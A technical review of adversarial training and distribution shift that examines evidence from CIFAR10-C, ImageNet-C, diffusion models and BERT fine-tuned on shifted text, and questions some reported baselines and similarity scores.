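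A $W_2$ version of PGD based on this rule reduces the accuracy of leading CIFAR10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of attack-resistant networks, more than a strong attack on each image separately does. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$, average accuracy was 45.46% under the $W_2$ attack and 57.66% under the image-by-image attack. With an $\ell_2$ radius of $1/2$, the accuracies were 61.69% and 75.78%. Networks that resist uniform perturbations are therefore considerably less accurate when an attacker can distribute the same budget unevenly across images.

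The strength of the attack also depends on the loss it maximises. When Bai and colleagues used cross-entropy in the $W_2$ attack with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, accuracy fell only to 61.32%. This was a smaller drop than the separate attacks caused, although the $W_2$ ball contains every distribution those attacks can produce. Cross-entropy keeps rising on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack uses part of its budget on them. The attack that reached 45.46% used a loss that is constant on misclassified images, which leaves the budget for the others. Bai and colleagues outline two training methods for finite $p$ but do not evaluate them, so they have measured the weakness but not shown that training can remove it.

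### Lower worst-case loss, lower accuracy

Theorem 3 concerns the loss that training minimises, usually cross-entropy, while users mostly care about accuracy. Loss and accuracy can rank models in opposite orders, as the earlier ten-class example showed. Le and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and several other common losses, and for every positive radius and every $p$, there are data and two classifiers such that the classifier with the lower worst-case loss has a worst-case error close to 100% and the other has a worst-case error of zero.

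With two classes, a correct answer always has a cross-entropy below $\ln2\approx0.693$ and a wrong one at least that much. On a single image, the better loss therefore belongs to the better answer. The disagreement appears only after averaging over images. Suppose all of 100 images show cats:

- Model A gives "cat" a margin of $-0.01$ on 95 images and 10 on the other five. It gets 95 images wrong with a loss of 0.698 each and the other five right with almost no loss. Its average loss is 0.663.
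- Model B gives "cat" a margin of 0.01 on every possible image. It gets every image right with a loss of 0.688.

If the margins of model A stay constant over a wide region around each image, no permitted perturbation under $W_\infty$ changes these numbers. Model A then has a lower worst-case loss than model B, even though model A has an error of 95% and model B has no errors. Under finite $p$, a little mass can leave these regions, but we can make the effect on model A's loss as small as we like by placing the five easy images far from the rest. Model A's error approaches 100% as we increase the share of hard images and bring their margins closer to zero.

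Le and colleagues found the reversals among trained networks by comparing a CIFAR10 ResNet-18 with eight other models. For each model, they used the same candidate altered images and chose the masses twice, once to maximise the error and once to maximise the cross-entropy. One comparison started from the full test set, and another used a single test image chosen separately for each pair of models. The single-image comparison shows only that a reversal is possible. Both comparisons rely on attacks, so a stronger attack on one of the models could change an ordering.

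A reversal this large can happen only when the loss is fairly high, because a very low worst-case cross-entropy also limits the worst-case error. In the example, both models have losses close to $\ln2$.

### Training image generators on their own errors

Adversarial training can also address a shift that a model causes itself. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. It is trained on real images with added noise, but during generation each input after the first is the model's own previous output, which contains errors, so the inputs come from a different distribution. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the model for the distribution near the real noisy images on which it performs worst.

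They measure nearness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{\tilde q(x)}\right],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the real noisy images and $\tilde q$ the altered one. Under standard training, their bound on the final divergence adds up the errors of all the steps. If the worst-case loss at every step and the divergence at the start are all at most $\eta$, they prove that the final divergence is also at most $\eta$. The output of each step then stays within the ball that the training for the next step covers.

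A KL ball and a Wasserstein ball contain different shifts. Moving 1% of the inputs gives a KL divergence of at most about 0.01, however far they move, while $W_2$ grows with the distance. Conversely, if one pixel value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, adding 0.1 to it gives a $W_2$ of 0.1 but a KL divergence of 50. The theorems of Yi and colleagues about Wasserstein balls therefore do not apply to KL balls. Wang and colleagues instead prove that ordinary noise prediction becomes equivalent to their worst-case problem when the noisy images are suitably perturbed. In practice, they use adversarial training to find the perturbations. They report that this reduced the mismatch when generating CIFAR10 and ImageNet pictures and images from text.

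## Does adversarial training help on corrupted images?

Yi and colleagues tested their claim on images altered by synthetic noise, blur, weather or digital effects. On CIFAR10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR10, adversarial training raised average accuracy by more than 13 percentage points, and an independent group found almost the same gain. The reported gain on ImageNet-C is larger, but its baseline is implausibly low. Even the noise and brightness shifts in CIFAR10-C lie well outside the Wasserstein balls that the theorems cover.

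### The experiments

Hendrycks and Dietterich built both benchmarks by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the test images of CIFAR10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each dataset, Yi and colleagues trained three ResNet34 models on the uncorrupted training images, one with standard training, one with adversarial training under an $\ell_2$ limit and one with adversarial training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Training lasted 200 passes through the data on CIFAR10 and 100 on ImageNet. Adversarial training used eight attack steps per image on CIFAR10 and three on ImageNet.

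The $\ell_\infty$ limit was $2/255$ on both datasets. The $\ell_2$ limit was $2/12$ on CIFAR10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the $\ell_2$ limit is much weaker than the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A picture of the usual $224\times224$ pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each of them by $2/255$ gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3.0, which is about twelve times the $\ell_2$ limit. Accordingly, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 74.01% to 68.36% under the $\ell_\infty$ limit but only to 73.66% under the $\ell_2$ limit.

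For CIFAR10-C, Yi and colleagues report accuracy at the highest severity only. Averaging their figures within each group of corruptions gives:

| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.82% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 73.5% | 57.9% | 57.75% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 94.93% | 63.3% | 74.5% | 76.3% | 68.0% | 71.00% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.48% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 73.7% | 68.8% | 73.78% |

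The three types of noise account for about half of the total gain. Accuracy fell sharply on some other corruptions, which the group averages do not show. On low-contrast images, it fell from 36.83% to 19.49% under the $\ell_2$ limit and to 16.10% under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%. On fog, it fell from 67.03% to 51.08% and 41.00%, respectively. Accuracy on brightened images fell only slightly, from 90.69% to 89.37% and 88.15%.

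### An implausible baseline on ImageNet-C

Yi and colleagues report ImageNet-C accuracies of 14.97% for standard training, 36.26% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training and 33.38% for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, which they say are averages over all five severities. A network that classifies 74% of clean images correctly should score much higher than 15% on this average, because it includes mild corruptions.

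In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested a standard ResNet-50 on 12 of the 15 corruptions, also averaging over severities. Its accuracy was 76.23% on clean images and 50.92% on corrupted ones. On the same 12 corruptions, Yi and colleagues' standard network averages 15.9% and their $\ell_2$ adversarially trained ResNet34 averages 37.4%, which is more than 13 points below the standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 is a somewhat stronger network, but its lead on clean images is only about two points.

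The comparison is rough because Yin and colleagues generated the corruptions in memory, while the published ImageNet-C files are compressed, which can lower accuracy. But compression alone is unlikely to explain the difference. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) used the published files for 100 of the 1,000 classes. Its standard ResNet-18 reached 47.5% accuracy averaged over severities and 25.4% at severity 5. Telling 1,000 classes apart is harder, so about 15% would be believable for a standard network at severity 5.

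Yi and colleagues may therefore have compared a baseline at severity 5 with adversarially trained networks averaged over all severities. This is a guess, but such a mix-up could produce the whole result. For the standard network of Kireev and colleagues, switching from severity 5 to the average adds 22 points without any change in training, while the reported gain from $\ell_2$ adversarial training is 21 points.

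The results for individual corruptions also look odd. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, accuracy rises most on fog, brightness and contrast, the same corruptions on which adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR10-C. It rises from 6.21% to 36.52% on fog and from 4.31% to 31.73% on contrast. Yin and colleagues summarise earlier work by Ford and colleagues, which found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast on both ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C. An error in preparing the images for the standard network could also explain some of this.

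If the rows are not comparable, we cannot use the ImageNet-C figures to determine whether adversarial training helps, or by how much. Kireev and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions on their 100 classes. Average accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.4% with $\ell_2$ adversarial training and to 47.7% with $\ell_\infty$. For ImageNet pictures, a gain of about one point is therefore better supported than a gain of twenty.

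### The CIFAR10-C result holds up

On CIFAR10-C, the two groups agree closely. At severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions, they report:

| Training | Yi and colleagues | Kireev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.75% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 71.00% (radius 0.167) | 71.8% (radius 0.1) |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 73.78% (radius 2/255) | 71.2% (radius 1/255) |

Kireev and colleagues used a smaller network and one attack step per image instead of eight, so the gain doesn't depend on the exact architecture or on a thorough search for the worst perturbation. They also found a gain of about ten points, averaged over severities, with a larger network. When they repeated a closely related training method with three random seeds, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

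Reporting only severity 5 makes the gain look larger. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are smaller at lower severities. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, $\ell_2$ adversarial training raised accuracy by 3.5 points at severity 1 and 13.9 points at severity 5. The relative reduction in errors varied less, from 28% at severity 1 to 33% at severity 5.

Whether adversarial training appears to help also depends on how the errors are averaged. Yin and colleagues trained an adversarial network whose accuracy on CIFAR10-C was 81%, compared with 77% for a standard one. But its mean corruption error was 108, where anything above 100 is worse than the standard network. This measure divides the network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error, then averages the ratios as a percentage, so it gives great weight to corruptions that a standard network already handles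 well. On brightened images, adversarial training raised the error from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, while on glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, it lowered the error from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46.

On the same measure, the severity-5 results of Yi and colleagues are about 72 for the $\ell_2$ network and 68 for the $\ell_\infty$ network, so there is still a gain. The results likely differ because of the strength of the training. The adversarial network of Yin and colleagues lost nine points of accuracy on clean images, whereas those of Yi and colleagues lost almost none.

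Adversarial training also made the networks' confidence more accurate on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. With $\ell_2$ adversarial training, this error fell from 16.6% to 10.5% on CIFAR10-C, but rose from 2.9% to 3.7% on clean images. Calibration matters for the theory because cross-entropy, unlike accuracy, penalises mistakes more when the network is confident.

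### How large should the perturbations be?

Yi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 experiment with thirteen $\ell_2$ limits, from $2^{-5}/12$ to $2^7/12$, and nine $\ell_\infty$ limits, from $2^{-4}/255$ to $2^4/255$. Accuracy on corrupted images first rose with the limit and then fell. Their explanation is that a larger limit makes the network more input-robust but eventually lowers its accuracy on clean images, and the risk on shifted data depends on both.

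Kireev and colleagues found the same pattern. These are their accuracies on CIFAR10-C, averaged over severities, for different $\ell_2$ limits:

| Corruption | 0 (standard) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
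| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| All 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The best $\ell_2$ limit overall was 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 commonly used in research on $\ell_2$ attacks. For $\ell_\infty$, accuracy was 82.7% at $1/255$ but 73.8% at the usual $8/255$, slightly below the accuracy of standard training. This helps explain why several earlier papers concluded that adversarial training does not help against corruptions. They tested published networks whose developers had chosen the limit to resist attacks.

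Choosing the limit by its score on the test corruptions could exaggerate the benefit. To check this, Kireev and colleagues chose the limit using four other corruptions and got the same limits on CIFAR10. But those four resemble the main fifteen, so the check does not show that a limit of 0.1 would suit a very different shift.

Yi and colleagues also trained on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR10 images, in steps of 10,000, and found that accuracy on corrupted images increased with the number of training images. They regard this as consistent with their theorems, whose sampling term falls as $1/\sqrt n$. But almost any training method improves with more data, so the result doesn't support their bound in particular, and the bound is still vacuous at 50,000 images.

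### Why noise gets easier and fog gets harder

Yi and colleagues suspect that fog, contrast and brightness corruptions shrink the pixel values, which makes a perturbation of fixed size relatively larger. Suppose a stripe that distinguishes two classes differs from its surroundings by $10/255$. If the contrast falls to a fifth, the difference is only $2/255$, and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training has made the network insensitive to changes of that size. They suggest a smaller perturbation limit for these three corruptions.

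The explanation is plausible for contrast and fog but less so for brightness, because brightening an image raises pixel values instead of shrinking them. The table above also gives little support for the suggested remedy. Smaller limits reduce the loss of accuracy, but even a limit of 0.01 lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast, so the best tested limit for both is zero.

Yin and colleagues offer a broader explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad gradations of light, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur texture. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, but photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise mainly obscures the fine detail. Many blurs also remove or change fine detail, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on the broad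 gradations.

A standard network relies heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the network still reached 50% accuracy. Adversarial training appears to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, the broad gradations in an image. This helps when a corruption damages the fine detail and hurts when it damages the low frequencies.

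To test this, they added random patterns with an $\ell_2$ norm of 8 to CIFAR10 images, restricting each pattern to chosen frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the patterns contained only the very lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did far better on high frequencies. Since the size of the change was the same throughout, the difference must come from its direction.

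This explanation is incomplete, because networks do not always become robust to the frequencies perturbed in training. When Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs contain little energy there, but cannot ignore low frequencies without losing most of the picture. Real fog also has a structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks.

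### Are the corrupted images inside the ball?

The theorems cover only small shifts. In the earlier examples, an $\ell_2$ training limit of $2/12$ corresponds to a $W_2$ radius of at most about 0.0083, and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $2/255$ to a $W_\infty$ radius of $1/255$. Even the training limits are much smaller than the corruptions.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves an image with 3072 values by about $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is 5.54 for $\sigma=0.1$. Kireev and colleagues measured the distances between clean CIFAR10 images and their noisy copies in the benchmark, which average 2.19, 3.26, 4.31, 4.83 and 5.34 for the five severities. Dividing by $\sqrt{3072}$ gives noise levels of about 0.040, 0.059, 0.078, 0.087 and 0.096. The strongest noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the measured distance is slightly smaller than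 5.54 because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

The next table sets the measured distances at severity 5 beside the changes in accuracy that Yi and colleagues report for $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

| Corruption | Mean $\ell_2$ distance | Multiple of $2/12$ | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 2.38 | 14 | +13.7 |
| Defocus blur | 2.98 | 18 | +12.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.34 | 32 | +35.6 |
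| Contrast | 9.51 | 57 | −17.3 |
| Fog | 10.20 | 61 | −16.0 |
| Frost | 10.26 | 62 | +18.5 |
| Snow | 12.17 | 73 | +10.0 |
| Brightness | 12.95 | 78 | −1.3 |

The mean distance across all 15 corruptions at severity 5 is about 6.9, or 41 times the training limit. Even the mildest corruption in the benchmark, defocus blur at severity 1, has a mean distance of 0.43.

These distances do not quite prove that the corrupted sets lie outside the ball, because pairing each image with its own corrupted copy is only one transport plan, and another pairing might give a smaller average distance. For brightness, we can bound the distance under every plan. Changing the average pixel value of an image by $a$ requires an $\ell_2$ change of at least $a\sqrt{3072}\approx55a$. If a corruption raises the average brightness of the whole collection by $a$, every plan must therefore move the images by at least $55a$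 on average. A rise of just over 0.003, less than one step on a scale from 0 to 255, puts the new distribution more than $2/12$ away.

A similar argument works for noise. Each image can be described by 3072 wave amplitudes, and the 1536 with the highest frequencies represent its fine detail. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ adds a random vector of length about $0.1\sqrt{1536}\approx3.9$ to these 1536 amplitudes. If the fine detail of a clean image has length 10, which is generous for a photograph, the fine detail of its noisy copy has length about $\sqrt{10^2+3.9^2}\approx10.7$. Images with less detail gain more. A transport plan that increases the average length by 0.7 must move the images by at least 0.7 on average, which is over four times $2/12$. This also exceeds 0.43, the largest $\ell_2$ change possible when each pixel value moves by at most $2/255$, so the noisy images are outside the $W_\infty$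 ball as well.

The gains on CIFAR10-C are therefore evidence for adversarial training as a method, but they do not test the theorems. Fog and frost images are almost equally far from the clean images on average, yet the $\ell_2$ network loses 16 points on fog and gains 18 on frost. A single bound for every shift up to a given size cannot predict whether a particular shift will produce a loss or a gain.

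### Why a small limit can help against large noise

Kireev and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models can withstand corruptions far larger than the training limit, but not attacks far larger than it. For noise, they cite a geometric explanation from Ford and colleagues. An attack moves an image straight towards the decision boundary, while noise spreads the movement over 3072 directions, almost all of which are irrelevant to the classification.

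Suppose the boundary near an image is flat. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves the image by about 5.5 in total, but its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. An image 0.05 from the boundary crosses it with a probability of 31%. If adversarial training pushes the boundary back to $2/12\approx0.167$, the probability falls to 4.8%. Protecting against worst-case changes of 0.167 therefore also protects against random changes more than thirty times as large.

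This argument holds only if the noise has no preferred direction. Fog lightens whole regions of an image together, so a large part of the change it makes can lie along a direction that the network uses for classification. A margin of 0.167 offers little protection against a change of 10 in such a direction.

### Comparison with data augmentation

If noise accounts for much of the gain, training on noisy images might work as well. Kireev and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave an average accuracy of 80.5% on CIFAR10-C, below the 83.4% of $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Adding stronger noise to half of the images gave 85.0%.

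The first version does worse because the network adapts to one noise level. In 3072 dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.05$ nearly always has a length close to 2.8, so training rarely includes smaller noise. The network's loss was lowest at almost exactly the training noise level and higher on cleaner images. Leaving half of the images unchanged largely removes the problem on CIFAR10. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the loss at the worst perturbation within a ball bounds the loss at all smaller ones.

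Noise training has an unfair advantage on this benchmark, which includes Gaussian noise and two similar types. On the other 12 corruptions, average accuracy is 83.9% for training with noise on half of the images, 83.8% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training and about 80% for standard training. Noise training and adversarial training are practically equal on these 12, and the gain from adversarial training over standard training is less than four points, compared with nearly nine on the full benchmark.

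More varied augmentation does better. AugMix combines several transformed versions of each training image, and its full form adds a loss term that penalises different predictions for different versions. Kireev and colleagues also developed a form of adversarial training called RLAT, which perturbs the network's internal signals as well as the pixels. Their accuracies, averaged over severities, were:

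| Training | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 84.1% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 85.0% | 55.2% |
| AugMix, full form | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix, full form, with RLAT | 89.6% | 61.1% |

On ImageNet images, AugMix gains almost 12 points and $\ell_2$ adversarial training about one. Adding RLAT to AugMix brings another one or two points, so their benefits do not fully overlap. Some of AugMix's lead may come from operations that resemble the test corruptions. One of them reduces the number of colour levels, which looks somewhat like JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from another augmentation method, AutoAugment, before testing it on CIFAR10-C. It still reached 86%, five points more than their adversarially trained network, and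 it improved accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions, where adversarial training lowered it.

Newer work mostly adapts pre-trained networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 40 of them on six datasets, with common corruptions among the test conditions. All 240 combinations of network, loss and fine-tuning procedure use adversarial training, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $4/255$ and ordinary augmentation. TRADES, a loss that separately penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, does better overall than standard adversarial training. But the study has no networks fine-tuned on augmented images alone, so it cannot show whether adversarial training works better than augmentation alone. Its limit is also four times the one that worked best for Kireev and colleagues on CIFAR10-C, although the best limit may differ for pre-trained networks.

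## Does adversarial training help language models on shifted text?

Yi and colleagues also trained a language model on one kind of text and tested it on another. Adversarial training raised accuracy by one to two points on two of their three tasks and gave mixed results on the third, judging how similar sentences are. They do not mention repeating any of the runs, and some of the scores on the similarity task are implausibly high. A later study with harder shifts found no significant gain from five methods for improving robustness.

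### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

The smallest possible change to a sentence is a different character, whereas every pixel in a photograph can change slightly. Searching for the worst change of wording is also slow. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ possible replacements for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. Ten words with five replacements each give about 60 million. Many of these versions would also need a different label, and a person has to identify them.

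*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token (a word or part of a word). If $Z$ records which tokens occur in a sentence and the matrix $V$ holds the embeddings, the network receives $X=VZ$. Adversarial training then works as it does for images, but it adds the perturbation $\delta$ to $VZ$ and limits the Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$, which is the $\ell_2$ norm of all the changes in the sentence taken together. A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word.

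FreeLB starts each update from a small random perturbation and takes $K$ steps to increase the loss. At each step, a single pass through the network gives two gradients, one for the perturbation and one for the parameters. FreeLB uses the first to move the perturbation and saves the second. After $K$ steps, it updates the parameters once, using the average of the saved gradients. Ordinary PGD training uses only the parameter gradient at the last perturbation, so FreeLB trains on more perturbed versions of each sentence with about the same amount of computation. Both need several passes per update, while standard training needs one.

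Adversarial training with strong perturbations usually lowers the accuracy of image classifiers on clean images. On text, however, Zhu and colleagues found that their adversarial training method, FreeLB, raised the average GLUE score of BERT-base, a widely used pre-trained model, from 78.3 to 79.4. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks that mostly tests models on new text from the same sources as the training data, so this improvement involved little distribution shift.

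FreeLB also made models more robust to perturbed embeddings. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the largest loss increase near the median sentence was 0.00061 after standard training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. After ordinary PGD training it was 0.0128, about 21 times the value for standard training. So adversarial training does not always produce input-robustness, even to the kind of perturbation used in training.

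### The radius depends on the model

For images, the distance between two inputs is the same whichever model receives them. With embeddings, the ground metric becomes

$$d_V(Z,Z')=\|VZ-VZ'\|_F,$$

and $V$ is one of the things that training changes. Two models therefore have different Wasserstein balls at the same radius.

Suppose a model gives "good" the embedding 0.2 and "bad" the embedding −0.2, then multiplies by 5 to get scores of 1 and −1. A perturbation of −0.3 moves "good" to −0.1 and turns its score negative. Multiplying both embeddings by 10 and replacing the 5 with 0.5 leaves every word's score unchanged, but the same perturbation now moves "good" only from 2 to 1.7, which gives a score of 0.85. The second model is therefore robust at a radius of 0.3 and the first is not, even though they produce the same scores on any text.

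In BERT, this rescaling needs no change to later layers. BERT adds the word embeddings to position and segment embeddings, then rescales the sum to a fixed variance. Multiplying all three by ten leaves the output practically unchanged but makes any fixed perturbation of the word embeddings a tenth as large relative to them. So adversarial training could lower its loss partly by enlarging the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier method normalised the embeddings, which prevents this, and that their own method does not normalise them. Setting the radius as a fraction of $\|X\|_F$ would also help. Yi and colleagues use fixed radii, including when they compare the robustness of BERT and its successor RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

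Training $V$ also causes a problem for the proof that sorts inputs into cells, because the cells must be fixed before seeing the data. Learning $V$ from the training sentences changes which sentences fall in a fixed cell of embedding space. Freezing $V$ during fine-tuning would solve this, but the bound would still be vacuous.

### Does the ball contain any other text?

Yi and colleagues trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.0 or an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.001. For comparison, their untrained model draws embedding values at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. At BERT's size, each embedding has 768 values, so two tokens are about $0.02\sqrt{2\times768}\approx0.78$ apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ limit lets one token move by at most $0.001\sqrt{768}\approx0.028$, about 1/28 of the distance to another token.

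Distances in a trained model differ, but if every pair of tokens differs by more than 0.001 in at least one of their 768 values, no permitted $\ell_\infty$ perturbation turns one sentence into another. The $W_\infty$ ball then contains no distribution of real sentences except the training distribution, so Theorem 1 does not cover any shift in text.

In the untrained model, the $\ell_2$ limit of 1.0 is large enough to replace one token but not two. That would allow "good" to become "bad", which reverses the correct label of a short review. A ball small enough to preserve every label may contain no text other than the original. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits words, which holds only if the radius is large enough to reach those edits.

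For $W_2$, an $\ell_2$ training limit of 1.0 with $\epsilon_0=0.1$ corresponds to a shift of 0.05, which allows a mean squared displacement of at most 0.0025. Replacing one token in a sentence produces a squared displacement of about 0.61, so a shift of this size can change one token in roughly 0.4% of sentences. The shifts in the experiments change nearly every sentence completely.

### Results on shifted text

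The test data follow Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, who built shifts by pairing similar datasets or splitting one dataset by source. Yi and colleagues used four of their seven datasets, two of them as a pair:

- SST-2 contains short comments by professional film critics, and IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The model decides whether a review is positive.
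- MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Training uses transcribed telephone calls, and testing uses letters and face-to-face conversations.
- STS-B asks how similar two sentences are in meaning. Two of its sources are captions (Images and MSRvid) and two are news (Headlines and MSRpar). The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings, times 100.

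Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for ten passes through the data, using three attack steps per update in adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data in the first four rows and correlation in the rest.

| Trained on | Tested on | Standard | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
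| Telephone | Letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| Telephone | Face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |
| Images | MSRvid | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
| MSRvid | Images | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |
| Headlines | MSRpar | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| MSRpar | Headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |

Adversarial training improved all four accuracies under both norms, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Its effect on the similarity scores was less consistent. From MSRvid to Images, both forms of adversarial training did worse than standard training, and from MSRpar to Headlines, the $\ell_2$ form did slightly worse.

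The accuracy gains do not seem to come from a better model overall. When Yi and colleagues trained on SST-2 with the $\ell_2$ limit, accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 93.57% while accuracy on IMDb rose by 1.44 points. Accuracy on telephone calls changed by less than 0.2 points, while accuracy on letters and conversations rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

A larger model would bring a similar benefit. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, moving from BERT-base to BERT-large, both with standard training, raised the same four accuracies by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Moving to the large version of RoBERTa raised them by 3.4 to 8.6 points.

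### Could the gains be chance?

Yi and colleagues give one number for each setting, with no error bars and no mention of repeated runs, although fine-tuning results depend on the random seed. Zhu and colleagues ran the large RoBERTa with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 1.7 points on a small GLUE task and 0.3 on SST-2. One of their five PGD runs on STS-B failed to train. These figures are for unshifted data, so they don't measure how much results vary on shifted text.

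The size of the test sets also matters. The MNLI sets for letters and conversations have just under 2,000 pairs each, so an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The largest gains amount to 32 more correct answers on letters and 40 on conversations. Most of the SST-2 accuracies fit a whole number of correct answers out of 872, the size of the public validation set. If Yi and colleagues used that set, the gain from IMDb to SST-2 is about 13 more correct answers. The IMDb test set has 25,000 reviews, so its sampling error is only about 0.2 points. The gain of 1.44 points there is too large to be explained by the choice of test reviews, but it could still be due to a lucky training run.

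The eight improvements are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the comparisons share baselines. The four MNLI comparisons all use the same standard model, so one poor run could have produced all four gains. The evidence against this is that Yi and colleagues' standard model did slightly better on both sets than Hendrycks and colleagues' model, which scored 82.3% and 80.8%. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, however, the two groups' standard models differ by 2.6 points, which is more than the gain from adversarial training.

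The standard STS-B test split has only 250 pairs from each source, so a correlation of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.02, or two points in the table. Neither the drop on the shift from MSRvid to Images nor the small gains elsewhere are therefore strong evidence of an effect. Even the largest gain, from 62.07 to 67.67 on the shift from Headlines to MSRpar, is doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues got 69.9 on the same shift with standard training.

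### Similarity scores that are too high

Yi and colleagues also report scores on data from the training source, but the ones for STS-B are hard to believe. The next table compares the two groups' results for BERT-base with standard training.

| Trained on | Same source, Yi and colleagues | Same source, Hendrycks and colleagues | Other source, Yi and colleagues | Other source, Hendrycks and colleagues |
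|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 98.38 | 91.8 | 89.52 | 89.5 |
| MSRvid | 98.55 | 92.4 | 84.12 | 85.8 |
| Headlines | 97.59 | 87.0 | 62.07 | 69.9 |
| MSRpar | 97.55 | 78.8 | 75.58 | 73.0 |

Three of the four scores on the other source agree to within three points, but the scores on the same source differ by 6 to 19 points. The large RoBERTa, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, scored only 86.8 on MSRpar. The human score on the GLUE leaderboard was 92.7 for the whole of STS-B.

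One possible explanation is that Yi and colleagues measured these scores on training examples, which a model may fit almost perfectly after ten passes. Adversarial training makes those examples harder to fit, and the scores are lower with it in seven of eight cases, for example falling from 98.38 to 96.39 on Images. This is a guess, and some other overlap between training and test data would have a similar effect.

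The error matters because Yi and colleagues use the gap between the two scores to separate robustness to shift from the general benefits of adversarial training. If the score on the same source really comes from training data, the gap also includes the ordinary generalisation gap and so overstates the damage from the shift. From Headlines to MSRpar, Yi and colleagues report a drop of 35.5 points under standard training, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 17.1.

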